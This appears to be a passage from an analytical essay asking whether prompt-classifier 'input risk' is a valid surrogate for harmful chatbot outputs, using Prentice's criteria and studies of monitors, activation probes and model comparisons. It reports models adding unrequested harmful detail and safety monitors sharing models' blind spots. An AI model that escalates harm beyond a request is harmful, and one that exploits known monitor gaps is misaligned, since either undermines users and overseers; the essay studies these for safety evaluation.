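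The prompt labels also group together different kinds of prompts. Only 520 of the 3,178 malicious prompts are plain requests for something harmful. The rest are prompt injections, which a model can follow without writing anything dangerous, so the rate for plain harmful requests may be higher than 6.7%. Of the benign prompts, 1,224 are real user requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. The team treated all of these as benign, so some of the 49 harmful responses to "benign" prompts may be answers to mislabeled harmful requests.

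### Harm that starts from a safe prompt

Input risk looks like a much weaker predictor of harmful answers if harm from innocent prompts counts. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) reports a smaller study at Microsoft. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 short prompts and sent each to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1, with no system prompt and with content filters off. They labelled every prompt and every response independently for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, on a scale of safe, low, medium and high.

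Of the 854 prompts that were harmful to some degree, the models answered 763 (89.3%) with a response of lower severity. The published counts imply that 745 of those responses were entirely safe and 18 were still harmful. Another 83 responses matched the severity of the prompt, and 8 exceeded it. In total, 109 of the 854 harmful prompts (12.8%) received a harmful response.

The 396 safe prompts led to 32 harmful responses, or 8.1%. Harmful responses were only about 1.6 times as likely after a harmful prompt as after a safe one (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.3). Hu and colleagues also consider a company that reviews responses only when the prompt is harmful. This policy would have a precision of 0.128 and a recall of 0.773, and it would miss all 32 harmful responses to safe prompts.

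In 40 cases, the response was rated more severe than the prompt, and Hu and colleagues describe two mechanisms. In unsolicited elaboration, the model adds harmful detail that the user didn't request. One prompt stated only that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe. The model agreed and described how the plates tightened and broke the bones in the victim's fingers, which the annotators rated as medium violence. In compliance escalation, the prompt is already harmful and the model answers it at a higher severity. One user mentioned an interest in bondage and listed some equipment, and GPT-5.1 replied with detailed instructions for using each item safely.

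These mechanisms need different safeguards. An input classifier would have flagged the prompts behind the eight compliance escalations, but a sentence about the history of the thumbscrew contains nothing for it to flag.

Neither example is very alarming, and a reader might reasonably object to calling a history lesson or safety advice harmful at all. The severity ratings allow a partial check. Of the 32 harmful responses to safe prompts, 29 were rated low, 3 medium and none high. If only medium and high severity count as harm, input risk is a considerably better marker:

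| | Mishra and colleagues | Hu and colleagues, any severity | Hu and colleagues, medium or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses after a risky prompt | 6.7% | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| Harmful responses after a safe prompt | 0.25% | 8.1% | 0.8% |
| Ratio | 27 | 1.6 | 6.6 |
| Share of harmful responses that followed a risky prompt | 97% | 77% | 93% |

The ratio of 6.6 is based on three harmful responses to safe prompts, so it is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 21). Still, the comparison suggests that much of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count as harm. Input risk seems to predict serious harm and requested harm better than milder harm that the user didn't ask for.

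How well input risk predicts harmful answers also depends on the kind of harm. When a prompt was sexual, 24.9% of responses were sexual as well, compared with 1.0% when it was not. For self-harm the figures were 11.3% and 0.5%, for violence 8.3% and 1.4%, and for hate 7.3% and 1.4%. The ratios run from about 5 to 24, all well above the 1.6 for harm of any kind. A classifier that reports the kind of harm it detected is therefore more informative than a single flag, at least about responses with the same kind of harm. An overall input-risk score would also hide that sexual prompts were about three times as likely to get sexual responses as hateful prompts were to get hateful ones.

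None of these figures shows how common harmful responses are in real use. The annotators wrote prompts to fill every category and severity level, so 68% are harmful by design. The trigger's precision of 12.8% depends only on what happens after a harmful prompt, so precision, unlike recall, would carry over to a different mix of prompts if the harmful ones resembled these.

Suppose 1% of the prompts to a real chatbot are harmful and the study's two rates still apply. Harmful responses to harmful prompts would then make up 0.13% of all traffic, and harmful responses to safe prompts 8%, so the trigger would catch less than 2% of harmful responses. But 8.1% is surely far too high for ordinary safe prompts, because the people who wrote the study's prompts were producing test cases for four kinds of harm, and most chatbot users ask about other things. If only one ordinary safe prompt in 10,000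 drew a harmful response, the trigger would catch about 93%. Hand-written prompts can't show which rate is closer to the truth, so we can't use them to determine whether input risk covers nearly all of the harm in a product or almost none of it.

### The same prompts on different models

Mishra and colleagues gave the same prompts to seven models, so input risk was identical for all of them, but the share of harmful responses ranged from 1.5% for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to 6.2% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Model size did not reliably predict this share. The larger model was safer within the Llama and Qwen families, but the largest Gemma model had the highest rate of all seven.

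The models also failed on different prompts. Of the 6,000 prompts, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model, including 159 that did so from exactly one and only 18 that did so from all seven. Models from the same family tend to share weaknesses. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models gave a harmful response and none of the other four did.

This limits what any score based on the prompt alone can achieve. A classifier that flagged exactly those 509 prompts would catch every harmful response, but only 1,535 of the seven models' approximately 3,560 responses to them were harmful, so its precision would be 43%. No classifier that ignores which model is answering can have higher precision on this dataset without missing some harmful responses.

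Real input classifiers fell well short of that. The team gave five of them only the prompts and compared their flags with the judge's labels on the responses. In the test set, 3.6% of responses were harmful. Llama Guard 3, a newer version of the classifier described earlier, caught 73% of the harmful responses, but its precision was 5.2%, not much above the base rate. Its AUPRC was 0.037, about the same as guessing. Prompt-Guard-2, a small model built to detect attempts to attack an AI system, had the best results, with 38% precision and 45% recall.

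The team then trained all five classifiers on prompts and responses together and tested them with the responses removed. Four of them reached a precision of 46% to 49% while catching 59% to 67% of the harmful responses. So the prompt does contain useful information for a classifier that has learned what to predict. With the response restored, precision rose to between 58% and 64% for those four, and from 7% to 75% for Llama Guard. Mishra and colleagues point out that a classifier trained from the start on prompts alone might have done better, and they didn't train one. (They also found that most of the benefit came from the first third of the response, which matters for systems that stop an answer partway.)

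In a second dataset from Hu and colleagues, the association between input risk and harmful answers varies by model. Six models answered the same 600 prompts from two public benchmarks, and GPT-5 graded the prompts and responses.

| Model | Harmful responses after a harmful prompt | Harmful responses after a safe prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17.2% | 6.3% | 2.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0% | 9.2% | 2.2 |
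| Grok 4 | 27.0% | 14.0% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 8.3% | 1.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 17.2% | 14.0% | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.4% | 8.6% | 0.9 |

Input risk did not predict harmful responses from gpt-oss-120b. Safe prompts drew slightly more harmful responses than harmful prompts did, but the difference could be chance. This model also had the fewest harmful responses overall, so, like OpenAI's "thinking" image generator, it may have already prevented the harm that input risk could have predicted. However, one model out of six is weak evidence for a general rule, and the grader marked some accurate historical or educational responses to safe prompts as violence.

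Further evidence suggests that classifiers and models share blind spots. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that safety monitors caught harmful requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often when the model refused them as when it answered them.

### Scoring a request and forecasting a response

An input classifier scores how harmful a request is, regardless of which model will answer it. A forecast estimates how likely a particular model is to give a harmful response to that request. The two are easy to confuse because both are available before the model writes anything.

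Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, make the distinction precise (this is a different Mishra). They study monitors that read a model's activations, the numbers in its hidden layers, as it processes a prompt. They write the score that such a monitor gives to prompt x on model m as

s(x) = a·J(x) + b·P(x) + noise,

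where J is a judgment of how harmful the request is and P reflects the model's plan to refuse it. The weights a and b can't be estimated directly, because the model forms its plan from the same features of the request that make it look harmful. So the researchers compare models instead.

Take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that exactly one of them refuses. Let π(A) be the probability that A's monitor gives a higher score to a prompt that A refused than to one that A answered, and define π(B) in the same way. Now suppose the monitor ignores the model and gives each prompt the same score for both. Every prompt that A refused is one that B answered, so if the score ranks A's refusals higher 70% of the time, it ranks B's refusals higher only 30% of the time. The quantity

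Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

is then exactly zero. It is positive only if each model's score follows that model's own behaviour. An input classifier gets zero on this test however good it is at recognising harmful requests, which is a formal version of the problem with the two chatbots and the phone PIN.

The test covered fifteen models and used Latent Guard, a monitor that compares a prompt's activations with the averages for known harmful and harmless requests. Π was 0.04 when Latent Guard read the activations at the last word of the request, and 0.23 when it read them a few tokens later, just before the reply. The model's own probability of opening with a refusal scored 0.45. The earlier activations therefore seem to hold information about the request that is much the same from model to model, while the later ones seem to hold information about how the particular model will respond.

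*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports a compatible result for variants of a single model. Researchers trained versions of Llama-3-8B that differed in how safely they responded, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell harmful from benign prompts by their activations. It did so easily in every version, regardless of how safely that version responded. The two sets of prompts came from different datasets, so the classifier may have picked up on topic or phrasing rather than harm.

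Predicting whether a model will refuse isn't quite enough to predict harm. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar had 135 responses to harmful prompts audited. None of the responses contained a standard refusal phrase, but only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in unusual words. A good predictor of harm therefore has to be trained on labels of the responses.

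### The best case for measuring before the answer

In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), Li, Yang and colleagues at Fujitsu trained probes to predict whether a model will respond unsafely to a prompt. These predictions can differ widely from scores for how harmful the prompt itself is. In one example, a user asks Llama-3.1-8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests gives the prompt a score of 0.998, while a probe trained to predict unsafe responses gives it 0.069. The model refuses the request.

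Earlier experiments tested how well a request's harmfulness score predicts an unsafe response. Averaged over four models, probes trained to detect harmful requests had an AUROC of 0.98 on requests but only 0.83 when used to predict unsafe responses. On Gemma-3-12B, the probe's AUROC was 1.00 for requests and 0.76 for responses.

For the newer forecasts, the team gave each of four models 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and had four AI judges assess the responses. A response counted as unsafe if at least three judges rated it unsafe. The forecast is a logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, on the activations in one layer at the last token of the prompt. Some requests appeared more than once, so the team kept all copies of a request together when splitting the data so that no regression was tested on a request it had trained on.

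| Model | AUROC, all prompts | 95% interval | AUROC, harmful prompts only | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | 0.967–0.995 | 0.973 | 49 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.938 | 0.904–0.966 | 0.898 | 52 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.899 | 0.859–0.932 | 0.810 | 174 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.889 | 0.807–0.947 | 0.850 | 42 |

The column for harmful prompts matters most because a classifier can score well on the full set just by separating harmful requests from benign ones. If all the unsafe responses followed harmful prompts, a classifier that made this separation perfectly, but used no other information, would score between 0.76 and 0.80 on the full set and 0.5 on harmful prompts alone. The forecast for Llama scored 0.973 on harmful prompts, so it could also distinguish the harmful requests the model would answer unsafely from the rest. Even the lowest score, 0.810 for Mistral, was far better than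 chance.

This is the strongest evidence that a measurement taken before the answer can track harmful output, and the result is much better than the low agreement and precision in the other two studies would suggest. But it isn't evidence for input classifiers. The reader has access to the model's internal state and was trained on the model's own responses, so it doesn't measure input risk as defined here.

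The result also has weaknesses. AI judges made all the response labels, so if they share a mistake, the reader can learn it and be scored as correct for repeating it. Three of the four models gave only 42 to 52 unsafe responses each, which is why the interval for Qwen3 is so wide. All the prompts came from one scenario, which varied whether a request looked like part of a test. On an outside dataset, readers identified harmful requests with an AUROC of about 0.88, against 0.61 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. That dataset has labels only for requests, so it is still unknown whether the forecasts of responses are as accurate on new sources.

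The accuracy of a forecast can also depend on how people run the model. When the team gave Llama the same requests as raw text, without chat formatting, the AUROC fell from 0.983 to 0.808. For Gemma, it fell from 0.938 to 0.721. The models responded differently without the formatting, so the readers had different outcomes to predict.

How well a probe appears to perform depends heavily on the baseline. In the earlier experiments, when the target was the response, the probes beat a list of 16 refusal phrases by about 0.40 in AUROC, but the list was a very weak baseline that did worse than chance on this data. The probes scored 0.01 lower than the best of several safety judges that read the actual response. Li and colleagues warn that they picked both the best judge and the best type of probe after seeing the results, and that item numbers in the prompts gave away some of the labels. They fixed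 the numbering for the newer forecasts.

A rebuilt version of N-GLARE, which rates models from their activations, had an AUROC between 0.24 and 0.53 on individual cases, no better than guessing. N-GLARE may still rank whole models well, because that is a different task from predicting individual cases.

Forecasting harmful answers still requires looking at actual outputs. Li and colleagues had to generate and judge about 1,000 responses from each model before they could train its reader. A company with a new model would have to do the same, because the new model has different activations and refuses differently. The trained reader can then score further prompts with very little computation. But if the company retrains the model to refuse more, or a new system prompt makes it more compliant, the reader may keep predicting the model's earlier behaviour, and the company can only find out by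 judging more responses.

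## The Prentice criteria applied to input risk

A measurement can predict harmful answers and still mislead people about an intervention's effect on them. Haematocrit was similarly misleading as a guide to the dose of epoetin. Before people judge an intervention by a measurement, they need to know that the measurement will change when the outcome does. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed the first formal conditions for establishing this.

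Prentice, a biostatistician, wanted surrogates that supported unambiguous conclusions about treatments, while other statisticians at the time were content with endpoints that were easy to measure and well correlated with the true endpoint. Under his definition, a measurement is a surrogate for a true endpoint if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint. The definition covers only whether there is an effect. Prentice considered requiring a link between the sizes of the two effects, but thought a yes-or-no link would be much easier to apply.

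A measurement can meet this definition for some treatments and fail it for others. Prentice's example is smoking history as a surrogate for lung cancer. It may work for comparing educational programmes, which prevent cancer by getting people to smoke less. It is no use for comparing drugs meant to protect the lungs, because a smoker's history would be the same whether or not the drug worked.

### The four criteria

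Let Z be the intervention (1 for cases that get it, 0 for cases that don't), S the surrogate and Y the true endpoint. Statisticians usually list four conditions, as Wang, Sandrock and colleagues do in *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* (2011):

1. The intervention affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
2. The intervention affects the true endpoint: P(Y | Z) ≠ P(Y).
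3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: P(Y | S) ≠ P(Y).
4. Given the surrogate, the true endpoint is independent of the intervention: P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S).

The last condition matters most. It can be called the capture criterion, because Prentice wrote that a surrogate should "capture" the treatment's effect. It is met when, among cases with the same value of S, those that got the intervention have the same outcomes as those that didn't.

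To see why this matters, split the outcome by the value of the surrogate:

P(Y | Z) = Σₛ P(Y | S = s, Z) · P(S = s | Z).

If the capture criterion holds, the first factor doesn't depend on Z. If the intervention also doesn't change S, the second factor doesn't depend on Z either, so the intervention can't have affected Y. Any effect on Y must therefore show up in S. The converse requires that S predicts Y and that changes in S don't cancel out. A new rule might deter many mildly suspicious requests and attract a few very dangerous ones without changing the total harm. Prentice thought it would usually be safe to rule this out.

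By the same equation, the capture criterion must be false if an intervention changes Y but does not change S at all.

(The criteria match Prentice's definition exactly only for binary endpoints, as Molenberghs et al. (2002) point out. A yes-or-no flag is on firmer ground here than a raw score.)

### A surrogate computed from the request

Let X be the whole request, including any earlier conversation and files that come with it. An input classifier computes S = f(X). Write h(x) for the chance that the system gives a harmful answer to request x. Then

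P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σₓ h(x) · P(X = x | Z),

where h may also depend on Z. An intervention can reduce harmful answers by changing which requests arrive, by changing how the system responds to them, or both. But S depends only on the requests.

Suppose first that the model stays fixed and an intervention, such as a warning on the sign-up page, acts only on users. The warning doesn't change how the model answers any particular request, so h is the same with and without it. Y is therefore independent of Z given X, and the full request meets the capture criterion.

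Nobody can plot the full text of a million requests on a chart, though, so people use the score instead. Given a score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) = Σ h(x) · P(X = x | S = s, Z), where the sum is over requests x with f(x) = s.

The last factor is the mix of requests that get the same score. If the warning changes that mix, the capture criterion can fail even though the model hasn't changed. The exception is when every request with the same score has the same chance of a harmful answer. An ordinary input classifier's score doesn't have that property, though a perfect forecast of this particular model's behaviour would.

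A change in the mix of flagged requests can make input risk fall much more than harmful output. Hu and colleagues found that 24.9% of sexual prompts and 7.3% of hateful ones led to responses with the same kind of harm. At those rates, 1,000 flagged requests, half of each kind, would lead to about 161 such responses. If a new rule drove away 400 of the hateful requests and none of the sexual ones, input risk would fall by 40%, but harmful responses would fall by only 18%, to about 132. The chance of harm given a flag would rise from 16% to 22%.

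Prentice met a similar problem in breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer in place of deaths. The category had to be broad enough that women outside it had almost no risk of dying from breast cancer, but narrow enough that women inside it had the same risk whether or not they'd been screened. These requirements are hard to meet together, and input classifiers have the same difficulty. A low threshold leaves little harm among unflagged requests, but it groups together requests with very different chances of a harmful answer. Prentice suggested that more detailed surrogates might help, such as one that also recorded whether any disease remained after treatment. For input classifiers, that would mean reporting input risk separately for each kind of harm, which would fix the problem in the example above but not one caused by a change in the mix of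 hateful requests.

If the intervention changes the model and the requests stay fixed, X has the same distribution for both models, and so does S, whichever classifier f is used. Y can still change, so input risk fails both the first criterion and the capture criterion.

### Four kinds of intervention

The table applies this to four interventions. The input filter has two rows because the answer depends on where someone takes the score.

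| Intervention | Does it change S? | Can it change Y? | Does S predict Y? | Does S capture the effect on Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, same requests | No | Yes | Usually, but better for some models than others | No, if there is an effect |
| Output filter, same requests | No | Yes | Usually | No, if there is an effect |
| Input filter, scored on arrival | No | Yes | Usually | No, if there is an effect |
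| Input filter, scored after blocking | Always | Yes | Only outcome data can show this | Yes, but only on paper |
| Change on the user side | It can | Yes | Usually | Only if the mix within each score stays the same or doesn't matter |

For the first row, the seven models that answered the same prompts are a very clear case. Their rates of harmful responses range from 1.5% to 6.19%, a gap of about 13 standard errors, while their input risk is identical. By Mishra and colleagues' figures, upgrading from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 to the 14-billion one would have halved the rate, from 3.1% to 1.5%, while upgrading from the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 27-billion one would have raised it by a fifth, from 5.1% to 6.19%. A company that tracked only input risk on these prompts couldn't have told which upgrade would reduce harmful responses.

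An output filter blocks model responses that look harmful. After retraining on the team's labels, Llama Guard caught 87.6% of the harmful responses in the test set, with a precision of 74.9%. The team didn't run a working filter, but at the published rates one would have blocked about 218 of the 249 harmful responses, along with about 73 safe ones. Measured input risk would be the same with or without the filter.

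In live use, a new model or output filter can affect input risk because people react to the answers they get. Someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the request, and someone who gets a useful answer may ask for more. But input risk then reflects only what users did next, not the change in how the system answers each request.

The input filter is unusual because it acts on what the score measures. It doesn't change scores taken on arrival, since users send the same requests as before, but it always improves scores taken after blocking, since it has removed every request its own classifier flagged. With the invented counts used earlier, a filter that blocked the 400 flagged requests would prevent 80 of the 100 harmful outputs, while one that flagged and blocked 400 requests at random would prevent about four. Yet both filters would reduce the share of flagged requests reaching the model from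 4% to zero.

Judging an input filter by its own score is therefore circular. The useful filter meets the capture criterion, because an unflagged request has the same chance of a harmful answer whether or not the filter is running. But distinguishing it from the worthless one requires knowing how often flagged requests lead to harm, which takes labelled outputs. A second classifier that played no part in the blocking would be a fairer check, but it may miss the same requests as the first, and it still measures requests rather than outputs.

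The remaining interventions are changes on the user side, such as warnings, age limits, account suspensions or a higher price. These correspond to Prentice's educational programmes, while a safer model corresponds to the protective drug. Input risk could be a real surrogate only for these user-side interventions in the table, and even then someone has to check the mix of inputs.

### Safer answers to the same requests

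In 2025 OpenAI published two sets of results in which requests stayed the same and responses improved. The first concerns a change in how the company trains its models to handle risky requests. Earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a replacement that grades each response for safety and helpfulness and rewards the model with the product of the two grades, so a clearly unsafe response earns nothing however helpful it is.

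Two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic composition from a distance illustrate the reason for the change. One is worded neutrally and the other more bluntly. OpenAI's older model o3 answered the neutral request in full and refused the blunt one. GPT-5, which had the new training, declined to give the operational details even for the neutral request, and offered general guidance and safer alternatives.

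For the main comparison, the team took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and had each model answer every prompt four times. A reasoning model labeled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious. The label was based only on the prompt, so it is a kind of input risk and is identical for every model tested. An automated grader then checked the responses against OpenAI's policies. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones.

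These figures are a direct test of the capture criterion. For inputs labeled "malicious", changing the model changes the rate of unsafe answers by 10 points.

o3 and GPT-5 differ in many ways besides safety training, so the new method may not account for all of the improvement. Yuan and colleagues therefore also trained a matched pair of smaller models that differed only in the safety method. The new method made responses safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on malicious ones, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about illegal activity. The cause of the improvement from o3 to GPT-5 doesn't matter for surrogacy, because input risk would have missed the improvement in any case.

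Input risk also would not have shown that unsafe responses became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Human reviewers who rated responses to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy also found an overall improvement, judging 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses safe, compared with 85% of o3's.

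The second set of results concerns people in distress. In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts and unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results both for fixed test sets of more than 1,000 conversations each and for live traffic:

| | Messages with possible signs | Acceptable responses on the test set, before | Acceptable responses on the test set, after | Fall in unacceptable responses in live traffic |
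|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.05% | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.03% | 50% | 97% | 80% |

The first column measures inputs, so a model update can't directly change it. If a company had published only that column, its data would have shown no sign of a very large improvement.

OpenAI's headline figure, a fall of 65% to 80%, comes from live traffic, where nobody held the requests fixed. OpenAI was also adding safeguards and moving some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the live figures mix several interventions. The new test sets give a cleaner comparison, but OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025), so their error rates overstate the problem in ordinary use. On a test of extremist content, the share of acceptable responses fell from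 93.3% to 92.5% after the update.

The labels behind the percentages are also uncertain. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of ratings.

OpenAI later gave GPT-5.5 Instant short summaries of safety-relevant context, an intervention that doesn't fit neatly into the table. Safe responses improved by 52% in cases about harm to others and by 39% in cases about suicide and self-harm. The summary doesn't change the user's message, so a classifier that reads only the message would give the same score with or without it. A classifier that also reads the summary might well give a higher score even though the answer is safer.

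### Problems with the capture criterion

A measurement that fails the capture criterion may still be useful. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015), in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, call full capture a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Most drugs have several effects, and so do most releases of an AI product. If a release changes both the users' requests and the model's answers, input risk might capture 80% of the effect on harm, which would fail the criterion but which many managers would be glad to have. MacCormick and colleagues also note that a surrogate doesn't have to be on the causal path to the outcome, provided that it reliably changes with the outcome.

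Passing a test of the criterion can also be weak evidence that the surrogate is valid. Researchers usually estimate the intervention's effect on Y, adjusting for S, and check whether the remaining effect is statistically significant. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the remaining effect is zero, though researchers may declare the surrogate valid because of it.

For example, Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked for the drug's maker, analysed 856 patients from a trial of natalizumab, the multiple sclerosis drug described earlier. They tested relapses in the first year as a surrogate for lasting disability over two years. The drug multiplied the rate at which disability worsened by 0.61 (P = 0.001). After they adjusted for relapses, the ratio was 0.91 (P = 0.55), and they concluded that relapses met the criterion.

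Those two numbers imply a 95% confidence interval for the adjusted ratio of roughly 0.67 to 1.24. That range is consistent with relapses capturing the whole effect, but also with the drug cutting worsening by a third through routes that relapses don't reflect, which is nearly as large as its total effect. The result may not carry over to other drugs. Another treatment, glatiramer acetate, reduced relapses but was not shown to slow disability over two years. Wang and colleagues recommend that the main trials of new drugs keep measuring disability directly.

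Harmful outputs are rare, so this mistake is even easier to make with AI. Suppose 2% of 1,000 flagged requests get a harmful answer before a change and 3% of another 1,000 do afterwards. Harm per flagged request has risen by half, but the P value is about 0.15, so input risk passes the test. A smaller study would make it even easier to pass. It is better to decide in advance how large a remaining effect would be tolerable, then collect enough labelled outputs to rule out anything larger.

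The hardest problem is that S and Y can have common causes that nobody has measured. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the general point that comparing cases that happen to have the same S is different from controlling S in an experiment. It attributes the objection to several earlier critics of the criteria.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. A company randomly assigns 20,000 users to the old or new version of its chatbot, and each user sends one request. The new version displays a warning that deters some people from sending risky requests. It also has a retrained model that is half as likely to answer any given request harmfully. Some users who send flagged requests are casually curious, while others are determined and know a few tricks, and the company can't tell them apart. Unflagged requests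 never get harmful answers.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests from casual users | 800 | 200 |
| Flagged requests from determined users | 200 | 200 |
| Harmful answers to casual users | 8 (1%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| Harmful answers to determined users | 20 (10%) | 10 (5%) |
| Harmful answers per flagged request | 2.8% | 2.75% |

The company sees only the totals, which show that input risk fell by 60%, from 1,000 flagged requests to 400, and harmful answers fell by 61%, from 28 to 11. The rate of harm per flagged request hardly changed, so the capture criterion seems to hold almost perfectly, and the company might conclude that input risk is an excellent surrogate.

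Two errors cancelled out. The warning deterred only casual users, so the remaining flagged requests were more dangerous on average, and the retrained model happened to offset this. If the company's next release has a similar warning but no retraining, input risk will again fall by 60%, but harmful answers will fall by only 21%, from 28 to 22. Randomly assigning users didn't prevent the mistake, because the company randomised who saw the warning, not who went on to send a flagged request.

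### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed a softer measure in 1992. Instead of requiring the surrogate to capture everything, they estimated how much it captures. If β is the intervention's effect on Y and βₛ is the effect that remains after adjustment for S, the proportion explained is

PE = 1 − βₛ / β.

A value of 1 means full capture and 0 means none. For natalizumab, using the logarithms of the two ratios, the value is 1 − ln(0.91)/ln(0.61), or about 81%. For a new model tested on fixed requests, with effects measured as differences in rates, the value is 0, because adjusting for something that didn't change removes none of the effect.

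This answers the complaint that Prentice's standard is too strict, and a number is more informative than a pass or fail. But the number is often very imprecise. MacCormick and colleagues warn that confidence intervals will be wide unless the intervention's effect on the true endpoint is more than about four times its standard error. In the natalizumab analysis, the effect was about 3.3 times its standard error, even though it was highly significant by the usual standards.

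PE isn't a true proportion either, because it goes above 1 if adjusting for the surrogate reverses the direction of the effect. This happens in the example of the rule that drove away hateful requests. Harmful responses fell overall but became more common among flagged requests, so the score would seem to explain more than 100% of the benefit.

PE also doesn't account for hidden common causes. In the chatbot example, PE would be close to 100%, even though the warning alone would have prevented only six harmful answers, compared with the 17 that the new version prevented.

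Newer methods of causal mediation analysis split an effect into the part that passes through S and the part that doesn't. They make such assumptions explicit but can still be fragile. *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation* (Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) applied them to a trial of solanezumab, an Alzheimer's drug that showed no benefit, with amyloid as the possible surrogate. Across several reasonable ways of measuring the variables and adjusting for others, the estimated effect through amyloid was always near zero, but the widest confidence interval was up to 17 times as wide as the narrowest.

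### Principal stratification

In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed grouping cases by two potential values of the surrogate: S(0), the value a case would have without the intervention, and S(1), the value it would have with it. This pair doesn't depend on whether the case actually received the intervention, so the comparison within each group is still a fair randomised one. Adjusting for the observed S doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the intervention can affect S.

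According to *Hard, harder, hardest*, an intervention should then have little or no effect on Y where it doesn't change a good surrogate S, and some effect on Y where it does. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, report that Frangakis and Rubin called the first requirement causal necessity, meaning that an intervention can affect the true endpoint only if it has affected the surrogate. Frangakis and Rubin also required S to predict Y well in a future study that measures only S.

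In the chatbot example, 400 users in each group would send a flagged request with or without the warning. Their score is the same under both versions, but their harmful answers fall from 22 to 11. Causal necessity therefore fails, although the ordinary adjusted comparison did not reveal this.

If we assume the warning doesn't provoke anyone into sending a risky request, those 400 users are the ones who still send flagged requests under the new version. Under the old version, they are mixed in with the 600 whom the warning would have deterred. Those 1,000 users got 28 harmful answers between them, and the 400 could account for any number from 0 to 28. The new version could therefore have given this group anywhere from 11 more harmful answers to 17 fewer. To narrow the range, the company would need further assumptions or good information about users from before the experiment. Medical researchers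 have the same problem, since no patient can both take a drug and not take it.

For a change of model, though, AI researchers can send the same request to both models and see both potential outcomes, which medical researchers usually can't do with a patient and two treatments. Both potential scores are also known, and they are equal because the classifier receives the same text each time. Every request therefore belongs to the group in which S doesn't change, and any difference in harmful answers violates causal necessity. The experiments by OpenAI and by Mishra and colleagues already have this form, so they can rule out input risk as a surrogate for those model changes without the assumptions that make principal stratification hard to use in medicine.

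## How input risk can fall while harmful outputs rise

Input risk can fall while harmful answers rise. This is worse than missing a change in how a model answers, because the fall in input risk then supports the wrong decision, as the count of early heartbeats did before CAST.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) formally defined the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. In this paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and improving the surrogate improves the true endpoint, but the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the formal definitions then in use. So knowing that a warning lowers input risk, and that lower input risk is associated with less harm, is not enough to tell whether the warning reduces harm.

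*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) recounts that in 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele studied the paradox with a weaker premise. The surrogate only has to be associated with better outcomes, whether or not it causes them. This version suits input risk better, because a score that a classifier only records can't affect the model's answer if the model doesn't receive it.

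### Where the paradox comes from

MacCormick and colleagues restate VanderWeele's analysis as three questions to ask about any surrogate. One is whether the intervention might worsen the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the drugs in CAST probably did. The same could happen if an AI company released a warning for users that lowered input risk, together with a retrained model whose worse answers increased harm.

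A surrogate and an outcome can be correlated only because something else causes both. This is always true of a score that nobody acts on, since the request determines the score and also shapes the answer. Suppose a company adds a feature that rewrites clumsy prompts in neutral, professional language. The classifier will probably flag fewer of them, but people want the same things as before, so there is no reason to expect fewer harmful answers. If the polished wording also makes the model slightly more willing to help, harmful answers will increase.

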